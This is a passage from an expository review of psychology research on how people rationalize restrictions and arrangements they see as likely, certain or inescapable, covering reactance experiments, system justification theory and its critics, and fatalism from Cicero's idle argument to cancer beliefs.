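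The F values could also be wrong, so the evidence might be weaker or stronger than this. The overall test of whether certainty had a different effect in the two countries does have three degrees of freedom, and its result is strong (F = 8.24, *p* below .001). So it is fairly safe to say that a certain ban and a likely ban at home led to different answers. It is less clear whether each of them changed people's answers from what they would have been with no ban in prospect.

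The groups were small, with about 25 students each in the first experiment and 32 people in the second. Neither experiment appears to have a published direct replication. Laurin and colleagues did not report asking readers how likely they thought the laws were, and they acknowledge that a person may see an absolute restriction as escapable or the reverse. They suspect that some restrictions, however certain, are too sudden or abhorrent for anyone to rationalize. Their example is a government announcing that the state will arrange all marriages from now on.

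They also apply the idea to the uprisings that were spreading through the Middle East as they wrote. On this view, people who think their government is permanent may rationalize what it does. Once similar governments nearby have fallen, theirs looks less permanent, and their anger may return even if their government behaves as it did before.

### Why 80 percent was enough for tuition

These results are hard to reconcile with the tuition study. Stanford students minded a large tuition increase less when they read that it was 80 percent likely, although nobody told them it was certain. Drivers, however, resisted a law when they read that it was very likely to pass. Aaron Kay worked on both papers, but the later one does not discuss this difference. It notes only that most research on rationalization had concerned events that had already happened or definitely would.

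The students' doubts about the forecast don't support the idea that rationalization needs near certainty. If it does, people who only partly believed in an 80 percent chance should have been the least likely to rationalize.

One plausible explanation is that a speed limit forbids something, whereas a tuition increase only costs money. The student may no longer be able to afford some things, but she is still allowed to do them. Reactance concerns freedoms, so it might not arise for elections and fees. Neither paper tested this, which would require presenting a fee and a ban to similar people, in similar words and with the same odds of taking effect.

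Another possible explanation is that the likely laws could still be stopped. Readers knew that officials had yet to vote, and seeing how a law might be stopped gives people a reason to oppose it. The tuition statement also concerned a decision by trustees, but it presented the decision as a forecast based on national trends and the university's finances, and national trends are hard to influence. The phone experiment gives this explanation some support. Changing the chance of defeat from quite small to reasonable made no detectable difference to the resistance, so perhaps any chance of stopping a law is enough. But every law that could still be stopped was also uncertain. Laurin and colleagues had no group that read of a 90 percent chance with no vote to come, so they could not separate the effect of hoping to stop a law from the effect of uncertainty itself.

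The two results may also conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers made different comparisons. The tuition researchers gave every student a forecast and compared higher odds with lower odds, while Laurin and colleagues compared likely laws with no law at all. Suppose people rate a restriction at 4 when nobody is proposing it, at 2 when it has a 20 percent chance, at 3 when it has an 80 percent chance and at 5 when it is certain. The tuition researchers would see a rise from 2 to 3 and call it rationalization, while Laurin and colleagues would see a fall from 4 to 3 in the same ratings and call it reactance.

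People answered similarly about the very likely and somewhat likely bans, which counts against a curve like this because it predicts less resistance to the likelier ban. With about 32 people per group, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. An experiment with both a no-forecast group and several different odds would settle the question, but neither paper includes one.

### Waiting to find out

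In *When to Fire* (2004), Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues found that even an 88 percent chance of being picked for a hypothetical date was too uncertain to change people's views. Students at the University of Virginia believed that a student of the opposite sex was choosing between them and a rival. Fake dating software put their chance of being picked at either 12 or 88 percent. While they waited, they could read about the good and bad habits of the student who was choosing.

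Among the 201 students analyzed, the odds of being picked did not affect how long people spent on the flattering and unflattering information. Those who did not yet know the result rated the date's appeal and the importance of being picked at 4.44 on a 7-point scale if their odds were poor and 4.25 if they were good. Ratings changed once people knew the result, with winners averaging 3.93 and losers 3.18. Losers also remembered fewer good things about the person who had turned them down.

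Wilson and colleagues then added odds of 1.5 and 98.5 percent, this time telling everyone afterwards that they had lost. Before learning the result, students with a 1.5 percent chance rated the date at 3.12 on a 9-point scale, and those with a 98.5 percent chance at 4.67. With odds of 12 and 88 percent the ratings were 4.14 and 3.60, a difference in the opposite direction that could easily be due to chance. Wilson and colleagues conclude that people start reinterpreting an event early when they are virtually sure of it and otherwise wait, because talking themselves into the wrong outcome can leave them worse off. For example, an employee who spends six months criticizing her company because she expects to be laid off will enjoy a promotion less.

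Only 53 students took part in this second experiment, or about 13 for each level of the odds. They also did not fully believe the percentages. Asked how much they had expected to be picked, students given 12 and 88 percent answered 3.14 and 3.62, a small difference. Even those given 98.5 percent answered only 4.83 (the first experiment had used a 7-point scale). The ratings might therefore have stayed the same at moderate odds because students did not believe the odds, rather than because they were waiting. The first experiment is better evidence for waiting, because expectations there differed more (3.21 against 4.39) and the ratings still did not differ.

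The students told to expect rejection did think less of the date beforehand, but their mood still fell by about half a point after they lost, about as much as that of students who had been nearly sure of winning. Students with moderate odds ended up slightly happier than when they arrived. If people reinterpret events early to reduce later disappointment, it did not work for the students who expected rejection. Wilson and colleagues suggest that those students had received two pieces of bad news, one from the software and one from the date.

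On the tuition study, Wilson and colleagues point out that people interpret a percentage differently depending on its source. Students may have trusted a university's trustees more than a dating program. The length of the wait may also matter, since the daters would know in minutes, while the tuition forecast covered three years. Wilson and colleagues note that staying undecided about a nearly certain loss can mean needless worry, but nobody in their experiments waited long enough to test this. The outcomes also differed in kind. A student who decides that an unobtainable date was unappealing is showing sour grapes, but the dating experiment could not show sweet lemons because students never rated being rejected.

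### The day the change takes effect

A law can be certain for months before it takes effect. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, tested whether opinions improve again when a change takes effect, comparing opinions in the days just before and just after three real changes. Apart from taking effect, the outcomes changed little in those few days.

Laurin used Facebook advertisements to recruit people in San Francisco for a survey about a citywide ban on selling plastic water bottles. Those who answered just after the ban began were more favorable than those who answered just before. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, a magazine report on the research, the earlier group had 29 people and the later one had 50. With groups of that size, a difference must reach nearly half a standard deviation to be statistically significant, so the survey may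 well exaggerate the effect. The two groups were also made up of different people, and some of those who responded before the ban began may have been hoping to stop it.

The second change was a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios in Ontario. This time Laurin questioned the same smokers twice, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*. The smokers first estimated how much of their smoking they did in various places, and read when and where the ban would apply. Estimates had not changed among those questioned again just before the ban began, but those questioned again just after it began said they had done less of their smoking in the forbidden places than they had first reported. Laurin interprets this as playing down how much the law affected them.

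This measure is unusual and useful because it concerns a fact about the smokers' own lives rather than their opinion of the law. However, the ban also changed where people smoked, and several days of smoking on the sidewalk may be enough to distort a smoker's memory of smoking on patios that summer.

Laurin registered the third study's design and analysis in advance. Americans gave their views of Donald Trump's presidency twice before the inauguration in January 2017 and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes became more favorable once the presidency had begun, even among people who had wanted another candidate and people who thought Trump had performed badly at the ceremony. Attitudes improved as the presidency came to feel more real, and Laurin takes that feeling to be the cause. The study measured the feeling but did not manipulate it, so improved attitudes could instead have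 made the presidency feel more real, or a third factor could have caused both.

The ceremony is one such factor. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government describes an experiment in which researchers encouraged randomly selected Americans to watch Trump's inaugural address and first speech to Congress. Afterwards, they were more likely to describe Trump as presidential. Laurin's critical viewers make this explanation less complete, though a person can dislike a speech and still be impressed by the oath, the uniforms and the crowd.

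If the three studies are right, certainty explains only part of the rationalization. Laurin says people were already finding ways to feel better about these changes while they waited, and did so more when the changes happened. She concludes that opinion polls about a planned policy will overestimate how much opposition it meets once it is in force.

### Fewer losses in view

A much larger body of data supports that last prediction. Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, combined survey answers from 49,674 people with six preregistered experiments on another 4,629. They found more reactance to planned policies than to policies already in force.

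The survey asked people in 26 European countries about smoking bans in 2005 and 2006. Faunalytics' *Getting Past The Growing Pains Of Systemic Policy Change*, a summary for animal advocates, gives the results for the three countries that went from planning a workplace ban to having one in that year. Average opposition, on a scale from 1 to 4, fell by 6 percent in Belgium and 17 percent in Scotland, but did not fall significantly in Spain. The survey's size can mislead, because the comparison of opposition before and after a ban involves only three countries, each with its own law.

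Spain's ban was partial and more permissive than the others, and Granulo and his co-authors suspect that this kept the debate going. Their guess fits well with the traffic experiments. A ban with exceptions is not absolute by Laurin and colleagues' definition, so we would expect people to keep resisting it. However, one country is weak evidence, and Spain differed from Scotland in many other ways.

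In the experiments, people read about a policy that was planned to start in a year or had been in force for a year, and then rated their anger at the government from 1 to 6. The policies included taxes on cars, alcohol and meat, compulsory vaccination, a speed limit on German motorways and a ban on driving to work. In every case, people were less angry about the policy if it was already in force, whether or not they generally favored vaccination or speed limits. Across the experiments, resistance was 16 percent lower for policies already in force.

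An alcohol tax doesn't forbid anyone to drink, but people were still angrier about it before it took effect than after, as they were with the bans. If costs can provoke this response too, the difference between a fee and a restriction doesn't by itself explain why the Stanford students in the tuition study softened while drivers resisted. But being angry at a government is different from thinking a tax is undesirable, and the tuition researchers asked only about desirability.

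Granulo and his co-authors attribute the pattern to a shift in attention. Before a policy starts, people think about the change and what they will personally lose. Once it is in force, they think more about the resulting situation, including the benefits to society. Böhm, in the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025), says that the personal losses "recede into the background".

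Three of the experiments tested this with the ban on driving to work. In one, 600 people said whether they had been thinking more about personal losses or social gains, and those who read about a future ban thought more about losses. In another, with 1,635 people, the half who wrote about what they might personally lose resisted the ban more. In the third, with 622 people, the half who read about the benefits the government hoped for resisted it less. These results show that attention to losses and gains can change how people respond to a policy, but not that attention is the only thing that changes when a policy takes effect. Any theory would also predict more annoyance from people who have just listed their losses.

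### Which opinion is the distorted one?

Attention and rationalization can produce the same poll numbers, but they differ on which opinion is skewed. If people rationalize, they judge the change too favorably afterward because they have talked themselves into liking it. If Granulo and his co-authors are right, people judged the change too harshly beforehand because they were dwelling on what they would lose, and their later opinion is more balanced.

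Attention to social gains does not easily explain the Trump study. Voters who opposed Trump had no obvious public benefits to think about after the inauguration, and they had not given up any habit because of it. The Ontario smokers also fit rationalization rather well, since they changed their account of their own past, which had nothing to do with the law's merits. Attention might still contribute if smokers who stopped dwelling on their losses also remembered smoking fewer cigarettes on patios.

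People may also learn from experience. A Scot who feared that the smoking ban would empty her local pub could find some months later that it was full and smelled better. That would give her a new reason to favor the law, so her change of mind would not be rationalization. The European surveys cannot distinguish this kind of learning from rationalization. Laurin's studies are less open to this problem because people had only a few days to learn what a president or a bottle ban would do.

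Experience also cannot explain the results of Granulo and his co-authors' experiments, because no participant had lived under the policies. But participants could still draw conclusions from the story they read. If a ban on driving to work has lasted a year, the country can evidently function with it. A policy planned for next year can still be stopped, so people have a reason to stay angry about it. The experiments therefore compared policies that differed in timing, in apparent success and in how settled they seemed, and any of these differences could have lowered the ratings. Including a planned policy that nobody could stop would have helped to separate their effects.

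Opposition sometimes lasts even after a policy takes effect. The *Scoping review of public attitudes to government active travel interventions* (2026) covers British schemes such as lower speed limits and streets with less traffic. Before the schemes began, drivers worried about parking and delays, and some parents worried about strangers. Support rose after some of them began, but not in every social group, and the data were mostly limited. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage shifted attitudes less.

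Political scientists use the term backlash for the cases that go worst for governments, in which opponents forcefully try to reverse a new policy. According to *Reactions to policy action* (2025), this has happened over climate change, migration, gender equality and civil rights, and researchers still do not know what conditions cause it. A law can be fully in force without seeming permanent to opponents who expect to repeal it after the next election.

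### When people can still change their minds

Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, studied permanence on a much smaller scale. They taught Harvard students to take and print photographs. Each student made two prints that meant something to her and had to give one up, supposedly for the project's files in England. Some could swap the prints within the next few days, but others could not change their choice.

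Gilbert and Ebert analyzed the reactions of 25 students, leaving out the only one who had asked to swap. Students whose choice was final came to prefer their print more strongly than those who could still swap (*p* = .03). The difference seemed to persist after the chance to swap had passed, though it fell just short of significance. Another 30 students predicted that the chance to swap would make no difference to how they felt.

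Gilbert and Ebert designed a second experiment to rule out the possibility that students who knew their choice was final might have been more pleased with it because they had chosen more carefully. Students ranked nine art posters, chose between their third and fourth favorites, and only then learned whether they could exchange the poster during the next month. Fifteen minutes later, those who could not exchange it ranked it an average of 0.71 places higher than before. Those who could exchange it had hardly changed its rank (−0.07). This result was also borderline, with 29 students and a *p* of .05.

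Gilbert and Ebert think that people who can still get out of something keep looking for faults in it. For example, a buyer who can't return a tiny sports car enjoys feeling like an astronaut in it, while a buyer who can return it wonders whether it is too small. The same habit might explain why drivers resisted a law that still had to pass a vote, although Gilbert and Ebert's students were choosing between things they liked and nobody was restricting them.

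The poster experiment also separates two parts of absoluteness that Laurin and colleagues had combined, certainty and permanence. All of the students were certain to have their poster, but only some could not exchange it. Those who could exchange it had influence over the outcome as well as a reversible choice, so the experiment does not show which of the two kept them from growing fonder of their poster. Finding out would require telling some students that the experimenter might exchange the poster regardless of what they wanted.

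Gilbert and Ebert finally described the poster experiment to another 89 students and asked which version they would rather take part in. About two thirds chose the version that let them change their minds, although it had left people less fond of their posters.

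## System justification and arrangements that seem inescapable

People can object to a tuition increase or a bottle ban before it takes effect, but they are born into a country's class structure, and they join companies that have already divided up work and pay. Few of them could change much about these arrangements even if they tried. Jost and Banaji (1994), in *The role of stereotyping in system-justification and the production of false consciousness*, proposed that people tend to see such arrangements as fair and legitimate anyway, "even at the expense of personal and group interest". They called this process system justification.

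Jost and Banaji began with stereotypes. Earlier psychologists had thought that people hold a stereotype such as "the poor are lazy" to excuse their own comfortable position or their group's treatment of another. But members of disadvantaged groups often accept unflattering stereotypes of themselves, and men and women hold much the same stereotypes of women. Self-interest and group loyalty should lead a poor woman to reject such beliefs. According to Jost and Banaji, she may hold them because they make her place in society look deserved.

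In *System Justification*, Jost, Liviatan and colleagues use the word "system" broadly, applying it to families, companies, governments, economies and even unwritten rules of behavior. They think system justification, unlike cognitive dissonance, also covers things people did not choose. They cite the study of voters and tuition as an example, so in their view people can respond to an imposed fee in the same way as to a whole economy.

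Jost and Banaji's 1994 version of the theory traced stereotypes to "information processing in an ideological environment" and not to individual motives. Later versions make the bolder claim that people are also motivated, often without realizing it, to think well of the arrangements they live under. The difference matters because a woman who has heard all her life that men make better managers may believe this without any motive to do so. In *A quarter century of system justification theory*, Jost (2019) acknowledges that direct tests of the motive came only several years after the theory.

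If people have a motive to justify the system, it should grow stronger when they need it more. Jost lists several conditions that appear to strengthen it: criticism of the system or a threat to it, a sense that it is inescapable, a long history, and feelings of powerlessness or dependence. In one study, people who felt more dependent on the police, the government or educational authorities also trusted them more. In another, British and American participants supported capitalism more when researchers made it seem old. Aaron Kay, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?*, stresses that people come to see the existing arrangement as the one that should exist, rather than merely putting up with it.

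### When leaving becomes harder

Having no way out is the closest of these conditions to inevitability. Laurin, Shepherd and Kay tested it in three experiments in *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo* (2010). In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System Are Likely to Defend the Status Quo*, half of 28 Canadian women read that leaving Canada would become easier over the next few years, and half read that it would become harder. All then read about gender inequality in Canada, including a claim that men's starting salaries were 20 percent higher than women's. Those who expected leaving to become harder were less likely to blame the system for the inequality.

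These women excused a pay gap that had nothing to do with emigration, so they were doing more than accepting the restriction itself. They may even have resented the restriction while excusing the pay gap. It made leaving harder but not impossible, and people in the traffic experiments resisted laws that were not absolute.

Everyone in this experiment read one of the two forecasts. Without a group that read nothing about emigration, it is hard to know which group's views changed. The women who felt trapped may have defended Canada. But imagining work in London may have made the other women more critical of what Canadian employers pay them, which would produce the same difference.

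The experiment also had only fourteen women per group, so the difference between groups had to reach nearly 0.8 standard deviations to be statistically significant. An experiment this small would detect an effect of typical size for social psychology about one time in five. The other two experiments give some support. One was designed to show that a motive was at work, and the other found a similar result when the system was the participants' own university.

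According to the Association for Psychological Science's *No Exit*, the effect disappeared when the researchers described Germany instead of Canada. This makes it less likely that reading about closed borders simply puts people in a more accepting mood. As with the phone ban in India, people seem to have changed their judgment only when the restriction applied to them.

The emigration result also bears on a question that Laurin and Jettinghoff raised later, whether system justification is a way of explaining one's own conduct or of taking too favorable a view of the world. If the women were explaining their conduct, it would seem that those who could easily leave Canada should have justified the system more, since they chose to stay and may want to defend that choice. Jost himself writes that, from a dissonance perspective, people should justify a stable system as long as they feel they are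 choosing to take part in it. But the women with less choice justified theirs more. Dissonance can still explain this if the women were excusing their failure to protest, as Laurin and Jettinghoff suggested, but then it is odd that the women who could easily leave, who had protested no more, did not need the same excuse. MAGIC Lab's *Rationalization*, a page from Laurin's research group, still leaves open whether rationalizing just makes people feel better or does something more useful.

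Some people reject a system they cannot leave instead of justifying it. When the Soviet Union refused exit visas to Jewish citizens, many of them formed dissident groups and attacked the whole regime, not only its emigration policy. The researchers suggest that Soviet repression may have been too dreadful to justify. Another reason may be that these people had made up their minds about the country and asked its officials for permission to leave before they learned that they couldn't.

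### What is and what ought to be

In 2009, Aaron Kay and several co-workers published a series of experiments on injunctification, their name for a related tendency to "see the way things are as the way they should be". For example, people may come to think politicians ought to be rich because so many of them are (Day and Fiske, 2017). *Women and (dis)interest in government* (Friesen, 2009), a thesis by one of Kay's co-workers, describes two further studies suggesting that the same tendency can help preserve inequality between men and women in politics.

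People can infer that an arrangement is good from the fact that it exists, without any wish to defend it. Someone who learns that most politicians are rich, for example, might suppose, perhaps wrongly, that rich people have more time for politics or that voters trust them with money. The results of the fourth of the 2009 experiments are harder to explain this way. Some participants read that Canadian society was deteriorating, and others that it was working well. Those who read about decline were more inclined to see the current share of women in politics as desirable. Bad news about a country is, if anything, a reason to trust its arrangements less, so a wish to defend the country is a good explanation for this response.

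This makes the effect of threat unusually important evidence for the motive. Jost counts at least 38 experiments, published between 2005 and 2017, in which criticizing or threatening a system increased responses of this kind. *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification* (Kay, Jost and Young, 2005) reports some of these experiments. Americans who had read about their country's decline judged powerful people to be more intelligent but less happy, and obese people to be lazier but more sociable. The first trait in each pair makes a person's position look earned, and the second offsets the advantage or disadvantage of that position.

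Kakimoto, Tsukamura and colleagues (2026), in *A Replication of System‐Threat Paradigm in Japan*, tried to replicate these effects in two preregistered experiments, but the predicted effects did not appear in either one. The researchers analyzed the data with Bayes factors, which compare how well the results fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no effect.

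Japan differs from the United States in many ways, and Jost has always said that the strength of the motive varies with people and circumstances. But *Examining the impact of system threat on evaluation of the poor* reports two more experiments with a similar outcome. The researchers expected people who read about a threat to the system to see the poor as lazier but also, in compensation, as more honest. The threat made no difference to either judgment, whether measured by rating scales or by a test of automatic associations. Neither this study nor Jost's count is a random sample of the evidence, because the study appeared in a journal that specializes in null results and Jost's count lists only experiments that worked.

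The threat effect is therefore doubtful, and so is the part of the 2009 paper that relies on it. The emigration experiments used a different method, which the Japanese studies did not test, so these failures have little direct bearing on their results. However, the failures weaken the evidence for the motive, and so weaken one reason to expect the emigration results to hold up.

### When the system could change

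People who can't leave an arrangement may still be able to change it. A Canadian who can't emigrate can still vote, join a union or complain to her employer, and she may have more reason to do so than someone who is about to leave. *Change We Can Believe In* (Johnson and Fujita, 2012) reports three experiments on changeability, in which people could choose to receive positive or negative information about the existing state of affairs. They preferred the negative information when that state of affairs was presented as changeable.

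In the Association for Psychological Science's *The First Step to Change*, India Johnson uses American education as an example. Anyone could find flaws in it, but people have to live with it every day, so they tend to focus on its good side unless they are motivated to change it. Johnson and Fujita propose that people also have a motive to improve the system, which competes with their motive to defend it.

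Their finding may not need a special motive to explain it. Knowing about a leaking roof is useful if you can repair it, but merely depressing if you can't. People who ask for bad news about something also don't necessarily think badly of it. A parent may want to hear about the faults of her children's school because she likes it and wants it to do well. Still, the result suggests that perceived inevitability could affect people's judgment without any rationalization. People who think nothing can be done about an arrangement may not bother to find out what is wrong with it, and then judge it fairly enough by the little they know.

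*Movin on Up?* by Day and Fiske reports three studies in which people who read that social mobility was low defended the system less than those who read that it was moderate. Both parts of the theory seem to predict the reverse, because low mobility means that most people are stuck where they are, and reporting it is a criticism of the system. But low mobility is also a good reason to think the system unfair, and people may have taken it as one. Although small, the emigration study is a better test of inescapability because it kept information about leaving separate from evidence about fairness.

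A further difficulty arises when a change to the system itself looks certain, because system justification should make people defend what exists, while anticipatory rationalization should make them favor what is coming. Jost answers that people begin to justify the new order once they see a change of regime as extremely likely. He points to Eastern Europe, where citizens had seemed docile for decades until communist rule no longer looked invulnerable in 1989. That is plausible, but it leaves the theory with no definite prediction for the period when the old arrangement still stands and people disagree about whether it will last. Some of the earlier support was also only outward, since people who fear the police have good reason to praise the government whatever they think of it.

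### Is there a separate motive?

The psychologists Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears agree that disadvantaged people often support the systems they live under, but doubt that a separate motive is needed to explain this. In *A social identity model of system attitudes (SIMSA)*, Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues (2023) offer eight explanations based on people's wish to see society accurately and to think well of the groups they belong to. A low-paid American might defend the American economy because she is proud of her country, because she expects people like her to do better in it one day, or because she is just describing how things are.

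Rubin earlier compared the last case to a football team that loses a match and admits it. Jost replies that a team that says "we lost" has already accepted the rules and the referee, since otherwise it would say "we were cheated". Jost has the better argument here, because Rubin and colleagues apply the explanation from accuracy only where people already see the ranking of groups as stable and legitimate. In a second paper that year, *Social identity explanations of system justification*, they confirm that their model presupposes the existing legitimacy of social arrangements. The model therefore doesn't explain why a badly paid worker considers her pay legitimate, which is what needed explaining.

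The hope explanation is more promising. It would account for Day and Fiske's results, since low mobility leaves people less to hope for. Jost disputes it, citing a survey of low-income Americans in which 24 percent believed they might become rich one day, 47 percent did not, and the rest were unsure. The optimists were no more inclined to defend the system than the others. Rubin and colleagues reply that they mean hope for one's group, not for oneself, and a woman can expect women's pay to catch up with men's without expecting to get rich.

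Their own evidence for this is mixed. In one experiment, 375 Australian psychology students compared their university with one that ranked higher or lower. When their university ranked lower and the rankings seemed unstable, students who identified with it more had more hope for its future, and this hope was linked to seeing the ranking system as fair. The psychologist Robbie Sutton, whom Jost quotes, objects that the students had read only that rankings go up and down from year to year, which gave them no reason to expect steady progress. In a later experiment with 200 American women, those who identified strongly as women supported the economic system more after reading that equality was slowly increasing. A larger study of 700, with a plan approved in advance, did not reproduce the predicted pattern with the original measures of identification. The pattern appeared only when the researchers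 used a measure of feminist identification instead, and for support of the economic system the confidence interval ran from 0.005 to 0.15, with its lower end just above zero.

National pride is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Rubin and colleagues think that people who depend on a country come to identify with it and therefore defend it. This explanation fits the emigration experiments as well as Jost's theory does. Canadian women can't be trapped in Germany and don't identify with it, so both explanations predict that the effect will disappear there. The university experiment has the same weakness, because students are often attached to the place where they study.

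To separate the two, researchers would need to study people who are stuck with something they feel no loyalty to, such as tenants with a landlord they can't afford to leave. Sutton makes the related objection that a person can be part of a system without belonging to it the way she belongs to a group. The university ranking is an example, since nobody is a member of a ranking. If tenants think better of the landlord's rules after learning they won't be able to move, pride in the group is unlikely to be the reason.

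Jost and his co-workers suggested in 2003 that the people worst off might sometimes defend the system most, because they had the most to explain away. They found signs of this in American surveys, including one of over 3,000 respondents in which the poorest were the most likely to say that large differences in income are necessary. Larger international surveys count against the idea. Mark Brandt tested 14 relationships between a group's status and its trust in the system, using data from 151,794 people in 65 countries, and in six of them the higher-status group trusted the system significantly more. Another analysis, of 38,967 people in 36 countries, found that people in higher social classes were generally more likely to consider the distribution of income fair.

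Jost replies that he only ever expected the disadvantaged to be the system's strongest supporters under some conditions, and that Brandt found little consistent evidence of self-interest either. Poor people often accept economic arrangements about as readily as richer people do, though they have less to gain from them. But the evidence does not support a general rule that suffering under a system makes people support it more.

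The theories also differ on group loyalty. Jost and his co-workers expected disadvantaged people who identify strongly with their own group to support the system less, because the motive to defend the group conflicts with the motive to defend the system. In a study of 12,788 people in 30 countries, those who placed themselves low in society but identified with their social class saw the system as more legitimate. This favors Rubin and colleagues, but it is only a correlation, and some people's tendency to agree with most questionnaire statements may have contributed to it. A separate motive to justify the system remains unproven. Even if group loyalty turned out to explain this support, removing the option to leave could still change how people judge the system.

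### Employees who cannot easily leave

Employment is a useful test because people differ widely in how easily they could find another job. In a nationally representative sample of employees in the United States, van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues (2015) found that those who depended more on their job financially saw their supervisor's authority as more legitimate. In other parts of the research, they prompted people to think about feeling powerless. According to Jost, this made participants more accepting of the gender pay gap and of unequal wealth, even when the researchers had mentioned discrimination as a possible cause.

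The experiments suggest that powerlessness can change people's views of society, but they didn't test views of the participants' own bosses. The finding about supervisors is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way. An employee who respects her supervisor may stay for years, take out a mortgage, and end up more dependent on her salary than a colleague who never trusted the company. People who badly need their job may also be careful about what they say about their boss, even in a survey.

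Studies of hospital workers show that employees don't accept every arrangement that seems to be coming. In two experiments with 101 and 68 people, Caricati and Sollami told nursing students and practicing nurses about possible government changes to the standing of doctors, nurses and other care workers. Some read that nurses would gain responsibility and pay, others that nurses would lose standing, and others that nothing would change for nurses. Participants considered the future arrangement fairer when nurses stood to gain, and less fair when they stood to lose, than when nothing would change for them.

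In a similar study of 71 health workers, those who thought their profession would gain standing were more likely to see the planned differences between professions as fair (a correlation of .53). Both results look like group interest. They do not refute the idea that people rationalize what is likely, because the researchers varied what would happen to the nurses, not how probable it was. The Stanford students also preferred tuition cuts to increases, yet they minded a large increase less when it was more likely. But if nurses who expected to lose standing did rationalize the loss, they did not do so enough to make it seem as fair as no change.

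An employee with several other job offers may need a salary as much as anyone, but she doesn't depend on this particular employer. If dependence and inescapability make people see an organization as legitimate, she should judge hers more critically than a colleague who has nowhere else to go. According to dissonance theory, she might judge it less critically, because she could leave at any time and may want to justify each month she chooses to stay.

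She might also approve of her employer simply because she liked it from the start. When people can leave easily, those who object to what a company does tend to go, so a survey of the remaining staff would find a lot of approval even if nobody had changed their mind. To distinguish this from rationalization, researchers would have to survey people when they join and keep surveying them, including those who leave.

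## Fatalism and the thought that someone else will do it anyway

Fatalism is the belief that what one does makes no difference to the outcome. It differs from rationalization, in which a person comes to accept the outcome, because a fatalist may still hate the outcome but do nothing about it. For example, an employee with nowhere else to go may think her company's pay rules are bad and tell her friends so, but never raise the matter with her boss because she is sure it would change nothing. She hasn't rationalized the rules, because she judges them as harshly as she ever did.

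What people think of an outcome and what they do about it can vary separately. The tuition increase gives an example of each combination.

| | Acts | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the increase bad | She collects signatures against it. | She complains to her roommate but stays home, since the trustees never listen. |
| Judges the increase good | She speaks in favor of it at a public meeting. | She is content to let the trustees get on with it. |

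The student who complains and stays home is the fatalist. A student who rationalizes moves from the top row to the bottom one, where she may do nothing or even help bring about the increase.

The fatalist and the rationalizer who does nothing look alike from the outside, because neither protests. Giving them some influence could help tell them apart. If both learn that 500 signatures would force the trustees to vote again, the fatalist should sign, because her only reason for staying home has gone, but the rationalizer may not, because she no longer minds the increase much. The test is imperfect because the news might also revive the rationalizer's old objections. In the traffic experiments, people seemed to object more to a change that someone could still stop.

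People can believe an outcome is certain and still act. A student may march against a tuition increase that she knows will pass, to make the trustees more hesitant to approve another.

### The idle argument

Cicero's *On Fate* (44 BC, published in Latin and English by the Logic Museum) sets out an argument that all effort is pointless. Ancient philosophers called it the idle argument, because anyone who followed it would never do anything. It concerns a sick person wondering whether to call a doctor.

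1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Either you are fated to recover or you are fated not to.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero adds that the argument doesn't need the word "fate". One can reach the same conclusion by starting from the claim that "you will recover" has been either true or false for all eternity.

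Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed that everything happens by fate, so he had to accept the third premise, but he disputed the first two. He said that some fated events are simple. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die that day whatever he does. Other events are fated together with the things that bring them about. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, nobody can add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman". If the wrestler Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. A recovery may be like this too, in which case calling the doctor is just as much fated as getting well.

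Suppose calling a doctor would raise your chance of recovery from 30 percent to 95 percent, and your sister knows that you always call one. She will put your chance of recovery at 95 percent, but only because she expects you to call. Calling would be pointless only if your chance of recovery were the same either way. The mistake in the idle argument is to infer this from the claim that the outcome is settled. People can make the same mistake about any outcome they call inevitable, which may be nearly certain only because so many people are working to bring it about.

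Chrysippus's reply doesn't show that the doctor will help. For an incurable disease, the chances of recovery with and without a doctor may really be equal, and only medicine can settle whether they are. Carneades, a later head of Plato's Academy, argued that if everything has earlier causes, then everything is bound together by necessity and nothing is in our power. But something is in our power, he concluded, so not everything happens by fate. Chrysippus had compared a person to a roller, which needs a push to start but then rolls because of its own shape. He thought that events prompt us in the same way, but our response comes from our own nature.

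The dispute continues. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) concedes that Alexander, an ancient critic of the Stoics, often misunderstood them, but defends one version of the idle argument he used against them. The sick person does not need to settle the dispute before calling the doctor, though, because the call can make her better whether or not she is free to make it.

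### Fatalism and precautions

People sometimes reason like this about real dangers. Nobody can stop an earthquake, but the damage depends a good deal on the buildings. In work published in 2001, the psychologist John McClure and his colleagues in New Zealand found that people judged earthquake damage more preventable when a news report described it as uneven, with some buildings collapsing while others stood. Readers then attributed more of the damage to building design. A report of general destruction makes the earthquake look like the whole cause. These findings concern judgments about damage, however, and people who think it preventable may still not take precautions such as bolting a bookcase to the wall.

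Niederdeppe and Levy (2007) compared people's beliefs about cancer with their behavior, using a 2003 survey of 6,369 American adults. About 27 percent agreed that people can't do much to lower their chances of getting cancer, 47 percent agreed that almost everything seems to cause it, and 72 percent agreed that there are too many recommendations to know which to follow. People with such beliefs were generally less likely to exercise weekly, eat enough fruit and vegetables, and avoid smoking.

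Only the first of those statements is clearly fatalistic. Someone who can't decide which advice to follow may still be sure that some of it works. The survey was also conducted at a single time, so it can't show whether the belief or the behavior came first. A woman may smoke because she thinks cancer is a matter of luck, or she may have adopted that view because she smokes.

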